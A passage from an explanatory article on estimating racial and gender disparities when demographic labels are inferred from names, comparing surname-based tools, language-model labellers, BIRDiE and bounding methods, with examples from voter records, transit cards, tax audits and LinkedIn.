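Using inferred race still exaggerated the gap for Black voters by about 30 per cent after the researchers added controls. With age and gender in the regression, the gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. When the researchers also added each ZIP code's median income, poverty rate and unemployment rate, the figures were $1.74 and $2.27. For Asian voters, however, the two estimates agreed to within two cents once the regression included age and gender.

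These data are a harsh test, because location strongly influenced both the label and the premium. The exaggeration would probably be smaller for an outcome that depends less on location. A tool that used only names would reduce the problem, but it would mislabel more people, and names can be related to outcomes in other ways.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

BIFSG labelled 81 per cent of these voters correctly, yet mixing people of different races under the same label was enough on its own to shrink the measured gap for Black voters by more than a third. This can happen because overall accuracy mostly reflects how well the tool labels the largest group, while the measured gap depends on who ends up under each label.

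Suppose the tool in the hiring audit has the same error rates but 900 of the 1,000 applicants are men. Its accuracy rises from 72 to 84 per cent, because it labels men more accurately than women. But it labels 117 men and 57 women as women, so only a third of the people with that label are women. Among the 826 people labelled men, 5 per cent are women. The formula gives 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28, so the gap of 10 points is measured as 2.8 points, down from 4.8 in the earlier example.

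Even a nearly perfect tool can distort an audit when the outcome is rare. If a company promotes 5 of its 500 women and 10 of its 500 men, the true gap is 1 percentage point. A tool that labels those 5 women as men and everyone else correctly is 99.5 per cent accurate, but the audit will find that the company promoted no women and about 3 per cent of men.

How much wrong labels distort the measured gap also depends on the fairness measure. An auditor may want to compare only qualified applicants, since an employer could have good reasons to reject the others. The probabilities in the formula must then describe qualified applicants. If women are half of all applicants but a tenth of the qualified ones, the same tool will understate the overall gap by about half and the gap among qualified applicants by almost three quarters. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris,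 Esuli and colleagues, 2021) cites research on measures of this kind which found that a more accurate tool does not necessarily estimate the gap better.

Different error rates can also create a false contrast between groups. If an employer's true gender gap were 10 points among both Chinese and other applicants, it would appear to be 4.8 points among the Chinese applicants. Among the others, it would appear to be about 9 points at Genderize.io's error rates for the whole survey. An auditor might wrongly conclude that Chinese women face less discrimination than other women.

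More data does not remove any of these errors, and it can make them harder to notice. With 1,000 applicants, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured hiring gap runs from −0.7 to 10.3 points. The auditor can't rule out that the employer treats women and men equally, but the interval includes the true gap of 10 points. With 100,000 applicants, the interval runs from 4.3 to 5.4 points, which looks precise but excludes the true gap.

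Kurbucz (2026) analyses this false confidence in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*. In the main simulation, keeping only each person's most likely group gave an interval that was 39 per cent narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1 per cent of the time. The probabilities were accurate there, so a better tool would not have helped. Kurbucz also shows that hard labels can distort some comparisons between groups much more than others, so an auditor can't assume that every gap in a report has shrunk by the same proportion. Some proposed remedies use the probabilities differently or correct for the errors.

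### People without a category

Attenuation shrinks a gap, but an audit without a non-binary category produces no figure for non-binary people. Suppose 20 non-binary people also apply to the employer in the original example, and the tool labels 10 of them women and 10 men. If the employer hires 5 of them, the same 25 per cent rate as for the other applicants, the measured gap between women and men will be about 4.7 points. If it rejects all 20, the gap will be about 5.0 points. An auditor would be unlikely to notice such a small difference, and one who did would take it for a change in how the employer treats women.

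With self-reports, the auditor could detect the discrimination from these 20 people alone. If the employer gave each of them a 25 per cent chance, it would reject all 20 by luck only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A tool that labelled every woman and man correctly would not help, because it would still spread the non-binary applicants across the other two groups. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that rigid categories can erase the needs and experiences of people who don't fit them.

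The categories "woman" and "man" also can't show whether an employer treats transgender women worse than other women. Worse treatment would slightly lower the overall hiring rate for women, but only if the tool labels the transgender women as women.

A missing category can distort the comparison between other groups as well. A tool built on American surname tables, for example, will probably label many people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. If a bank unfairly rejects these applicants, the measured approval rate for White applicants will fall. The gap between White and Black applicants will then appear smaller, and the bank will look fairer to Black applicants than it is.

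## Names left unlabelled, and language models as labellers

In the hiring audit, the tool labelled every applicant. Real tools often cannot label a name with confidence, and the analyst then has to accept the best guess, drop the person from the data or try a second tool. Guessing adds wrong labels. Dropping people can cause *selection bias*, an error that arises when the people labelled differ from those left unlabelled. A second tool helps only if it is accurate on the names the first could not label.

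This choice matters more now that researchers use language models to label names, because a model may leave half of a list unlabelled.

### Fare cards in Washington

Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, asked whether women in Washington, DC, make more of the bus trips that involve looking after other people, such as taking a child to daycare. They had the first names on 1.9 million registered fare cards but not the cardholders' genders. They looked up the 88,720 different names in Genderize.io, then checked lists of popular American baby names for the ones it couldn't label. Up to a third of the names were still unlabelled after both searches, but these were rare, appearing on only about 3 per cent of the cards.

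Nearly 4,000 riders had stated their gender in a survey, and the labels matched 94 per cent of their answers. The tool misgendered 3 per cent of White men, 7 per cent of White women, 11 per cent of Black women and 15 per cent of Asian women. The researchers reported 87 per cent accuracy for Black and Asian names, but by their own counts, that figure applies only to women. Accuracy for Black and Asian men and women combined was about 90 per cent.

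The team considered keeping only labels with a probability above 90 per cent. This would have made the remaining labels more accurate, but the probabilities tended to be lower for women and for Black and Asian riders, so the cut-off would have removed more of them. They accepted every best guess instead, which seems sensible in a study of how women travel.

In the survey, the tool also mislabelled 8 per cent of the women as men and 4 per cent of the men as women. At those rates, if women held 50.5 per cent of a set of cards, the tool would put their share at 48 per cent, which is the share the researchers found among the labelled cards. They attribute the low share to people with registered cards being more likely to work full time, but wrong labels could account for part of the shortfall.

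Dropping people without a label would have changed this dataset only slightly, because few cards lacked one. The effect can be much larger in an international dataset. At the coverage rates Wang and colleagues found for gender-guesser, dropping unlabelled people from a list with equal numbers of Italian and Korean scientists would leave nine Italians for every Korean.

### Language models that leave names unlabelled

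A language model can link names from many countries to genders and ethnic groups without a lookup table, because it is trained on a huge amount of text in which names often appear near pronouns, nationalities or religions. The analyst gives it a name and a list of categories and asks for one of them. The model may return a category, "Unknown" or a refusal to classify people by race.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, published in November 2026, Pipal, Wack and Vogel gave the same names to three language models and seven older tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran on their companies' servers, while Qwen 2.5 7B was small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers used the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, the names of 300 scholars cited in political science journals, and 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters. They asked for a best estimate from a list of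 categories that included "Unknown".

These are some of the results for the 17,998 voters who had described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Total accuracy is the share of all these voters who received a correct label, so it counts a missing label as a failure:

| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
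| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| wru, surname and address | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| wru, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |

Haiku had the highest conditional accuracy of any tool and the lowest total accuracy. Its lead over pyethnicity in conditional accuracy came from labelling easier names. Among the 9,088 voters whom Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right for 90.0 per cent and Haiku for 89.3 per cent. When the researchers kept only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest probabilities, 94.1 per cent of them were right.

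Pyethnicity's training data may have included some of the voters in the test, which would have given it an unfair advantage. Haiku beat the other older tools on the voters it labelled. Its lead over wru with addresses was 6.5 percentage points.

The surname-only version of wru labelled 82 per cent of the Black voters White and only 17 per cent Black. Haiku also labelled only 17 per cent of the Black voters Black, but mostly because it left three quarters of them unlabelled. Neither tool could be used to count Black voters. They made up 25 per cent of the full sample, but Haiku's labels implied 9.7 per cent and wru's implied 5.5 per cent. However, Haiku seldom labelled anyone else Black, so 96 per cent of those it did label Black were Black.

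Dropping the unlabelled voters would also have distorted the remaining sample. Haiku labelled 82 per cent of Hispanic voters but only 33 per cent of White voters, so the Hispanic share rose from 28 per cent of everyone in the test to 45 per cent of those with a label.

### Chinese names and cited scholars

The Chinese names came from records of about 30 million company shareholders, which show how many women and men have each name. The researchers chose equal numbers from four bands, ranging from mostly male to mostly female, so ambiguous names were more common than in most lists. Genderize.io labelled 79 per cent of them, Gemini 28 per cent and Haiku 8 per cent.

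Gemini's labels matched the more common gender for the name 88 per cent of the time, Haiku's 85 per cent and Genderize.io's 70 per cent. Haiku's lead over Genderize.io again came from labelling easier names. On the 735 names that both labelled, each was right 85.4 per cent of the time. Gemini was still ahead on the 2,308 names that both it and Genderize.io labelled, with 87.7 per cent right against 80.9 per cent.

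Gemini also labelled about a quarter of the names that Genderize.io could not, with no loss of accuracy. But because women and men share many of these names, Gemini's labels would on average be right for only 79 per cent of the people with each name it labelled, compared with 65 per cent for Genderize.io.

Language models did best on the scholars, whose names came from many countries. A research assistant had coded each scholar's race and gender from public profiles, so this test measured agreement with perceived race, not self-reported race. Haiku agreed with the assistant on race for 89.5 per cent of the scholars it labelled, compared with 80.3 per cent for surname-only wru and 71.0 per cent for pyethnicity. But the researchers had deliberately included many difficult names. After they weighted the results to represent all 197,000 cited authors, Haiku and surname-only wru both reached about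 94 per cent, and each labelled about two thirds of the authors. For gender, every tool was right for at least 97 per cent of the scholars it labelled.

### Changing the request

Haiku's coverage depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request. They tried four versions on 200 voters:

| Version of the request | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 80% |
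| With a note that the labels are for academic research | 82% | 61% |
| With five examples | 82% | 59% |
| Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" | 1% | too few to measure |

The note about research produced 64 more labels than the original request, but only about 20 more correct ones. In effect, it led the model to guess. The same happened with 200 Chinese names. The original request produced a label for 8 per cent of them, and 94 per cent of those labels were right. When the researchers asked which gender was more common for each name, Haiku labelled every name, but only 55 per cent of the labels were right, little better than chance.

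Extra information could also reduce coverage. In a test with 2,000 voters, Haiku labelled 54 per cent from their full names but only 31 per cent when the request also gave their county. The county should have made the task easier, and it made Gemini slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the longer request looked more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may teach a model to refuse. Haiku almost never refused to label gender, but in the main voter test about 21 per cent of its answers were outright refusals or blanks, and 29 per cent were "Unknown".

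A published coverage figure therefore applies only to one model with one request. The main request in this study oddly described the voters as "academic authors", which may have affected the answers.

### What the missing labels did to an age gap

Leaving names unlabelled shrinks the sample, and it can also bias the results if the people without labels differ from the rest. The researchers tested for this using the voters' ages. The White voters were 54.4 years old on average and the Black voters 50.1, a true gap of 4.3 years. When the researchers used Haiku's labels and dropped everyone without one, the gap was 10.3 years, 6.0 years too large.

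Part of this error came from wrong labels and part from missing ones. To separate them, the researchers took only the voters whom Haiku had labelled and calculated the gap using their self-reported race. It was 8.7 years. The total error then splits into two parts:

(10.3 − 8.7) + (8.7 − 4.3) = 1.6 + 4.4 = 6.0

The first part is due to misclassification, because it is the difference between using Haiku's labels and using the true ones for the same voters. The second is due to selection, because it is the difference between the labelled voters and all voters, with true race used for both. Even if all of Haiku's labels had been right, selection would have made the estimate 4.4 years too high.

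The Black voters for whom Haiku returned "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, so dropping them left a younger group. They may have been older because older Black voters are less likely to have distinctively Black first names, but this can't be confirmed from the study. The Black voters Haiku refused to classify were younger, at 47.5 on average, and dropping them offset some of the effect.

Weighting the labelled voters to restore the correct racial mix would not solve the problem, because it would give each labelled Black voter more influence but still leave them too young as a group.

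The older tools labelled nearly everyone, so they had almost no selection error. But their wrong labels made the age gap too small, by 0.5 years for pyethnicity and 3.1 years for surname-only wru. Gemini made the gap 1.4 years too large, mostly because of wrong labels.

### Adding a second tool

Using pyethnicity to label the voters whom Haiku had left out brought the estimated age gap to within 0.1 years of the true gap, but it made the estimate of the gap in party registration worse. The combination labelled 78.1 per cent of the voters correctly, slightly fewer than pyethnicity did alone.

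The second tool added so little because the names Haiku left unlabelled were also harder for pyethnicity. Pyethnicity was right for 90.0 per cent of the voters Haiku labelled, but for only 66.6 per cent of those it did not. Wru with addresses, a weaker tool, gained more from the combination. Alone it labelled 73.8 per cent of the voters correctly, and the share rose to 77.2 per cent when it filled in Haiku's missing labels.

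The researchers got better results by using both tools for everyone. They updated the BISG probabilities using the language model's answer, and counted a missing label as evidence too. Haiku left 75 per cent of Black voters unlabelled but only 18 per cent of Hispanic voters. If BISG gives a voter an equal chance of being Black or Hispanic and Haiku returns no label, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that the voter is Black rises from 50 to about 80 per cent.

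This method raised BISG's accuracy from 74.1 to 78.3 per cent with Haiku's answers and to 79.4 per cent with Gemini's, one point better than pyethnicity. It requires a sample of people whose race is known, to measure how often the model gives each answer for each group. It also counts the surname twice, because BISG and the language model both use it, so its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

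### Better results for language models

Other studies report more favourable results, partly because their prompts leave the model less room to abstain. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (January 2026), Dasanaike tested language models on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8 per cent of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for BISG. It correctly identified 82 per cent of the Black voters there, while BISG identified 49 per cent.

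The paper's abstract reports an even larger lead, 84.7 per cent against 68.2, but the two figures come from different tests. Gemini scored 84.7 per cent on a subsample of 300 voters, where BISG scored 79.8.

Much of Gemini's lead over BISG in the main test came from first names, which only Gemini was given. In an October follow-up, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) added first and middle names to BISG, which raised its score on the Florida voters to 78.0 per cent and cut Gemini's lead from about 16 points to 6.

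The October study's main request listed White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other", but not "Unknown", and nearly every voter got a label. A shorter request with only a name and a place often failed. With that request, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave no usable answer for 1,842 of 2,000 voters.

Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of the North Carolina voters, about 5 percentage points more than pyethnicity did in *Who Gets Counted?*. The two studies used different samples, and Gemini also had the voters' counties, but the result suggests that a language model can label nearly everyone and still be more accurate than the older tools.

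North Carolina publishes its voter register, so models might score well by remembering records from their training data. Both teams found little sign of this. Haiku was almost as accurate for people who registered after its training data ended as for those who registered earlier, and Gemini's advantage over BISG also held in Alabama and South Carolina, which do not post their registers publicly.

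More accurate labels also improved some estimates of racial gaps. When Dasanaike estimated gaps in how often people vote and in whether they live in richer neighbourhoods, the average error was 2.1 percentage points with Gemini's labels and 5.6 with those from BISG without first names. A language model relies less on the address than BISG does. In three of the four states tested, this roughly halved the tendency to mislabel Black voters more often in richer areas. It did not help in Florida or for Hispanic voters.

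### Other countries and newer models

Language models are most useful where no table of names exists. In Lebanon, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct religious sect, out of seven, for 66.5 per cent of voters in a sample with equal numbers from each sect. It was right for 97 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 per cent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. In India, Dasanaike asked Gemini to choose among four official caste categories. It was right for 75 per cent of people in land records from Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, and for 58 per cent of village leaders in Rajasthan, where they do so less often.

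When names are ambiguous, a language model tends to assign them to the largest group, much as a surname table does. Gemini's labels implied that 24.7 per cent of Ugandan voters were Baganda, the largest ethnic group, compared with 16.5 per cent in the census. In Costa Rica, they implied that 0.2 per cent were Indigenous, compared with 2.4 per cent in the census.

Language models also label gender well when names signal it clearly. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on lists of Japanese names, where it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, then used it to label Japanese book authors. The researchers could not test it on those authors, because most were too obscure for anyone to find their gender online. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models given only the names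 from 263 profiles on X, the social network, were right about gender for 94 per cent and about race for 69 per cent.

The models in *Who Gets Counted?* are no longer the newest. The researchers queried Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2026, and Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024. The October study tested 35 models between June and October 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Thirty of them beat the version of BISG that doesn't use first names in every state. With the models at their lowest reasoning settings, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version that does use them in every state. Its lead over that version ranged from 4.5 points in South Carolina to 0.4 in North Carolina, where the difference could easily be chance.

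Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Luna scored lower than the much older GPT-4o in all four states. Letting a model reason, which means producing intermediate steps before the answer, did not always help either. Reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash about 2 points more accurate, but GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 73 to 33 per cent because it labelled 91 per cent of the voters White, when only a quarter of them were. A researcher who checked only for missing labels would not notice the problem, because all of those voters had a label.

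## Estimating group differences without labelling individuals

An auditor can estimate the hiring rates of women and men without knowing any particular applicant's gender, even from names that are poor evidence about individuals. Some methods measure how often the labels inferred from names are wrong, and others use the hiring outcomes as evidence.

### Asking a sample

The simplest repair is to ask some people. In the hiring audit, the employer hires 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, but wrong labels turn these rates into 21.9 and 26.7 per cent. Suppose the auditor picks applicants at random, asks their gender and compares the answers with the tool's labels. With enough replies, the confusion matrix will show that 81.4 per cent of the people labelled "woman" are women, as are 33.1 per cent of those labelled "man". If *w* and *m* are the true hiring rates of women and men,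 then

0.814*w* + 0.186*m* = 0.219

0.331*w* + 0.669*m* = 0.267

The solution is *w* = 0.20 and *m* = 0.30, which are the true rates.

The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing the measured gap of 4.8 points by 0.48 (0.814 minus 0.331) roughly doubles both the gap and its sampling error. With 1,000 applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from −1.4 to 21.4 points, even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. If every applicant had stated their gender, the interval would run from 4.7 to 15.3 points.

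When the list of applicants is short, the names may add almost nothing to the survey. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants reply, the margin of error is about 12 points whether the auditor ignores the names and compares hiring rates among those 200, or uses their answers to correct the labels of all 1,000. But if 200 of 100,000 applicants reply, the correction reduces the margin to about 3 points.

The correction also fails if the error rates come from a different population. Across the whole survey by Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io misgendered about 2 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women. An auditor who applied those rates to this employer's applicants would raise the estimated gap only from 4.8 points to 5.2.

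The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the tool's errors are related to the outcome. When recruiters see only names and infer gender exactly as the tool does, the true gap is 4.4 points, the measured gap is 10 and the corrected gap is 20.7. To avoid this, the auditor has to measure the error rates separately among the people hired and the people rejected, which requires more replies.

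Missing labels can also bias estimates of group differences. In the voter study, Claude Haiku tended to leave older Black voters unlabelled, and *Who Gets Counted?* points out that a single confusion matrix cannot correct the resulting error in the age gap.

### Estimating each group's share

Fabris and colleagues estimate the share of women among people hired and among people rejected, then convert these shares into hiring rates.

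In the hiring audit, the tool labels 30.6 per cent of the 250 people hired as women. It gives that label to 57 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men, so

share of women = (0.306 − 0.13) / (0.57 − 0.13) = 0.40

So 100 of the people hired are women. The same calculation for the 750 people rejected gives 400 women, so the employer hired 100 of the 500 women, or 20 per cent. Fabris and colleagues use a small set of people whose group is known, and fit one estimator to those the system accepted and another to those it rejected, so that the errors can differ between accepted and rejected people.

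Another of their methods corrects for a difference in the share of women between the data a tool learned from and the group being studied. For example, a tool that learned from equal numbers of women and men will overestimate the probability that an engineer called Leslie is a woman, because most engineers are men. The method averages the tool's probabilities for all the engineers to get a first estimate of women's share, so the analyst doesn't need to know the share in advance. It then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust each engineer's probability to that share, averages the new probabilities, and repeats until the share stops changing. The method assumes that female engineers have the same mix of names as the women in the original data, and likewise for men.

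Fabris and colleagues compared six methods under conditions such as small samples and populations that had changed since the data were collected. Methods designed to estimate shares did better than cut-offs or weighting. Some estimated the gap between groups accurately despite classifying individuals poorly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. A company could therefore audit its decisions with software that would be little use for targeting particular people.

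### Using the outcome as evidence

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) estimates racial gaps in an outcome without a survey. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues introduced the method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. BIRDiE starts from the race probabilities that BISG calculates from surnames and addresses, then models race and the outcome jointly.

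The idea is easiest to see with two surnames in an invented town where everyone is Black or White. Of the people with surname A, 90 per cent are Black and 65 per cent are registered Democrats. Of those with surname B, 30 per cent are Black and 35 per cent are Democrats. If *b* and *w* are the shares of Black and White residents who are Democrats, and surnames make no difference to party within a race, then

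0.9*b* + 0.1*w* = 0.65

0.3*b* + 0.7*w* = 0.35

The solution is *b* = 0.70 and *w* = 0.20, a gap of 50 percentage points. If equal numbers of people have each surname, assigning each person their most likely race produces an estimated gap of only 30 points, and weighting each person by their race probabilities produces 19.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, and chance variation means that no pair of rates fits them all exactly. Solving the equations by ordinary regression can even give a negative rate. BIRDiE avoids this by alternating between people's races and the groups' rates:

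1. BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each race.
2. The software makes a first estimate of each race's party rates, for example by weighting.
3. For each person and each race, it multiplies the BISG probability by the estimated share of that race with the person's party registration. It then divides by the total so that the person's probabilities add up to one.
4. It uses the new probabilities as weights to re-estimate the party rates, then repeats step 3 until the rates stop changing.

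In the invented town, the gap starts at 19 points, rises to 30 after one pass and eventually reaches 50. By then, the probability that a person with surname B is Black, initially 30 per cent, is 60 per cent for Democrats and 14 per cent for everyone else. Weighting by these probabilities gives the right answer because they take account of the outcome.

As a by-product, BIRDiE updates the probabilities of each individual's race, which makes that race easier to guess. In a test on a million North Carolina voters, the most likely race was correct for 79.6 per cent before the update and 82.9 per cent after. An organisation that doesn't want to hold racial labels would have to delete these probabilities.

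### When names affect the outcome

BIRDiE assumes that the outcome and the name are independent among people of the same race in the same place. For party registration, this means that White voters called Smith are as likely to be registered Democrats as their White neighbours called Thomas. Weighting instead assumes that Black and White voters called Smith in the same place are equally likely to be registered Democrats, which is much less plausible.

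Weighting makes the better assumption when recruiters see only names and addresses. BIRDiE would fail because the name itself affects the decision, as it also would if a campaign used surnames to choose which voters to contact.

Broad racial categories can cause the same problem. Surnames distinguish Indian from Vietnamese Americans, for example, so if the two groups have different outcomes, surnames will be related to outcomes among Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin. North Carolina voters with surnames such as Smith and Williams were slightly more likely to be Republicans than others of the same race and county. But allowing for the surname groups changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 percentage point on average, and by 3.6 points at most.

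This check covers only differences between the nine groups. Without people's actual races, an analyst can't test the assumption fully.

### The party-registration test

In the million-voter test, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The better of two versions of BIRDiE estimated the gap at 48.5 points, while assigning each voter their most likely race gave 32.5 and weighting gave 24.1.

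*Who Gets Counted?* repeated the comparison on 19,418 voters from its own North Carolina sample. Among them, 20.4 per cent of White voters and 73.3 per cent of Black voters were registered Democrats, a White–Black gap of −0.529, or 52.9 points. BIRDiE with county data gave −0.541. These are the estimates from the BISG program wru and from BIRDiE, in points:

| Information used to estimate race | Most likely race | Weighting | BIRDiE |
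|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Surname and county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| Surname and census tract | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |

Across all the tools in the study, including language models, hard labels understated the gap by 36 to 65 per cent, and weighting understated it by 58 to 81 per cent. Switching to BIRDiE therefore helped much more than switching to a more accurate tool. Adding a language model's answers to the BISG probabilities did not demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates.

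BIRDiE got close to the true gap even with surnames alone, which gave the average Black voter only a 31 per cent probability of being Black. However, it did not correct the group sizes, and with surnames alone it put the Black share of the sample at about 15 per cent, when the true share was 25 per cent.

These results also depend on how BIRDiE treats geography. The version in the table assumes that each race has the same party rates in every county. With surnames alone, the two versions that let the rates vary between counties understated the gap by 9.2 and 12.0 points, although their assumption sounds more realistic. Half the counties had fewer than 80 voters in the sample, too few to separate the races when the probabilities are vague. With census tracts, every version was within 2.3 points of the truth.

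An analyst who doesn't know the true gap can compare the estimates from all the versions. These differed by up to 14.9 points with surnames alone, 8.2 with counties and 4.3 with tracts, so a wide range is a useful warning. A narrow range is less informative, because all the versions could share the same error. The best version may also depend on the outcome. The true age gap was 4.3 years, and the tract-based estimate was 0.5 years too small in the simplest version and 2.5 years too small in one that let ages vary by county.

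### Bounds on the gap

Without a survey or an assumption like BIRDiE's, the data may be consistent with very different gaps between groups. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show how to calculate the range of gaps that fit the data.

In the hiring audit, suppose the auditor knows how many women and men received each label and how many people with each label the employer hired, but not how many of those hired were women. Of the 350 people labelled "woman", 285 are women and 65 are men, and the employer hired 76.5 on average. Between 11.5 and 76.5 of those hired were women, because at most 65 could have been men. The employer hired 173.5 of the people labelled "man", and anywhere from none to all of them could have been women.

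These add up to between 11.5 and 250 hires among the 500 women, so the true gap could be anything from 45 points in men's favour to 50 points in women's favour. A larger list of applicants would not narrow this range, because it still would not show how many of the people hired under each label were women.

A more accurate tool would narrow this range. If the tool mislabelled only 7 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men, the range would run from about 16 points in men's favour to 2 points in women's, so the auditor still could not rule out that the employer hired men and women at the same rate.

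Kallus and colleagues got a similar result with real mortgage applications. When they inferred race from applicants' counties, incomes or both, their ranges for the gaps between racial groups were wide and included both the true gaps and zero.

Their method was more informative about software that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They inferred patients' race from genetic variants that are strongly related to race and also affect the dose a patient needs. Among patients who needed a high dose, the software was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others, and this was true across the whole range of possible gaps.

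### Race and tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, doesn't ask taxpayers their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much more often the agency audits Black taxpayers than others. The study uses about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for a normal audit. It calculates the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and the small neighbourhood where they lived.

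Kallus and colleagues' bounds were too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more often, so Elzayn and colleagues looked for two estimates, one likely to be too high and the other too low.

Weighting taxpayers by their estimated probability of being Black gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate understates the true gap if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability.

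For the other estimate, they used a regression to measure how steeply the audit rate rises with the estimated probability of being Black. In the invented town, the share of Democrats rises by 30 points when that probability rises by 0.6, which implies a gap of 50 points between probabilities of 0 and 1. For tax audits, the implied gap was 1.34 points. This estimate is too large if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits. That could happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes and the IRS audits low earners more.

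If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. To check the conditions, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race. Both conditions held in the matched data, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers.

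With so many returns, chance had almost no effect on this range. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) offers a way to also include uncertainty in the race probabilities, and doing so made the estimates only slightly less precise. The main risk is that one of the conditions fails, as may have happened with people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The estimates for them were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but in the North Carolina data the true gap was slightly above the higher estimate.

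Most of the overall gap came from people who claimed the credit. The IRS chooses most of the claimants it audits through an automated process that does not use race, and differences in how much tax claimants underreported did not explain the gap. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to a policy of looking for people who claimed too much in tax credits. In their simulations, the IRS would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants if it had looked for the largest total amounts of unpaid tax instead.

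### Encrypted estimates at LinkedIn

The tax researchers limited access to personal data by having Treasury economists carry out the steps that required names. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn restricts access further when it audits ranking systems. One team has the race estimates and another has the outcomes, and neither can see the other's data about individual members.

The software encrypts members' identifiers with a key from each team, so the teams can match their records without revealing who is in them. It also encrypts the outcomes in a way that lets the first team add them up and multiply them by known numbers. If a member has an estimated 70 per cent chance of being Black, for example, the software multiplies their encrypted outcome by 0.7 and adds it to the total for Black members. The second team decrypts only the totals, and the software deletes the data on individuals.

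LinkedIn combines BISG with the answers of the small share of members who have stated their race, but it first changes some of those answers at random. At one possible privacy setting, the software would keep a true answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise replace it with one of the five other categories. Nobody could then be sure of any member's true answer, but an analyst who knows these percentages can correct the totals for the random changes.

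Encryption protects members' privacy but does not correct LinkedIn's estimates, which rely on weighting and can understate gaps between groups. BIRDiE would be harder to run on encrypted data because it repeatedly recalculates each person's probabilities from the outcome. The regression estimate from the tax study requires only weighted sums of outcomes, so LinkedIn could probably add it and report both figures.

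### Gender and names outside the United States

According to *Who Gets Counted?*, no method of estimating gaps has yet been validated for gender or for names outside the United States. BIRDiE's equations would work with the probability that a person is a woman, but its assumption about names would be harder to defend for gender.

First names are related to age. American women called Madison, for example, are mostly younger than those called Leslie, so they probably earn less. Leslie is also more often a man's name than Madison is, so BIRDiE's estimate of the gender difference in pay could include part of the effect of age. An analyst could compare people of the same age, but lists of names often lack ages.

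International lists are harder to analyse because Chinese names in Latin letters are more ambiguous about gender than most European names. If Chinese researchers had fewer citations than European researchers of the same gender, this could distort the estimated gender gap. Estimating the gap separately for each country of origin would help, but the estimate for Chinese researchers would rest on little information about gender.

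For race, ethnicity and religion, the main obstacle abroad is the lack of data on names and on where groups live. Chasalow and colleagues took a first step by combining BIRDiE with their lists of typical surnames and testing the estimates on religious sects in Lebanon. They still needed the voter register to learn where each sect lived.

None of these methods can estimate outcomes for non-binary people without data on their names, and even with such data, their names might be too similar to other people's to tell the groups apart. A survey avoids this problem but would have to be large, because at the rate Lockhart and colleagues found among social scientists, 1,000 replies would include about seven non-binary people.

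## Remedies that depend on inferred labels

When an auditor uses inferred labels to count women, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but not when an employer uses them to decide whom to help. A man mislabelled as a woman gets help meant for a woman, and a woman mislabelled as a man does not get it.

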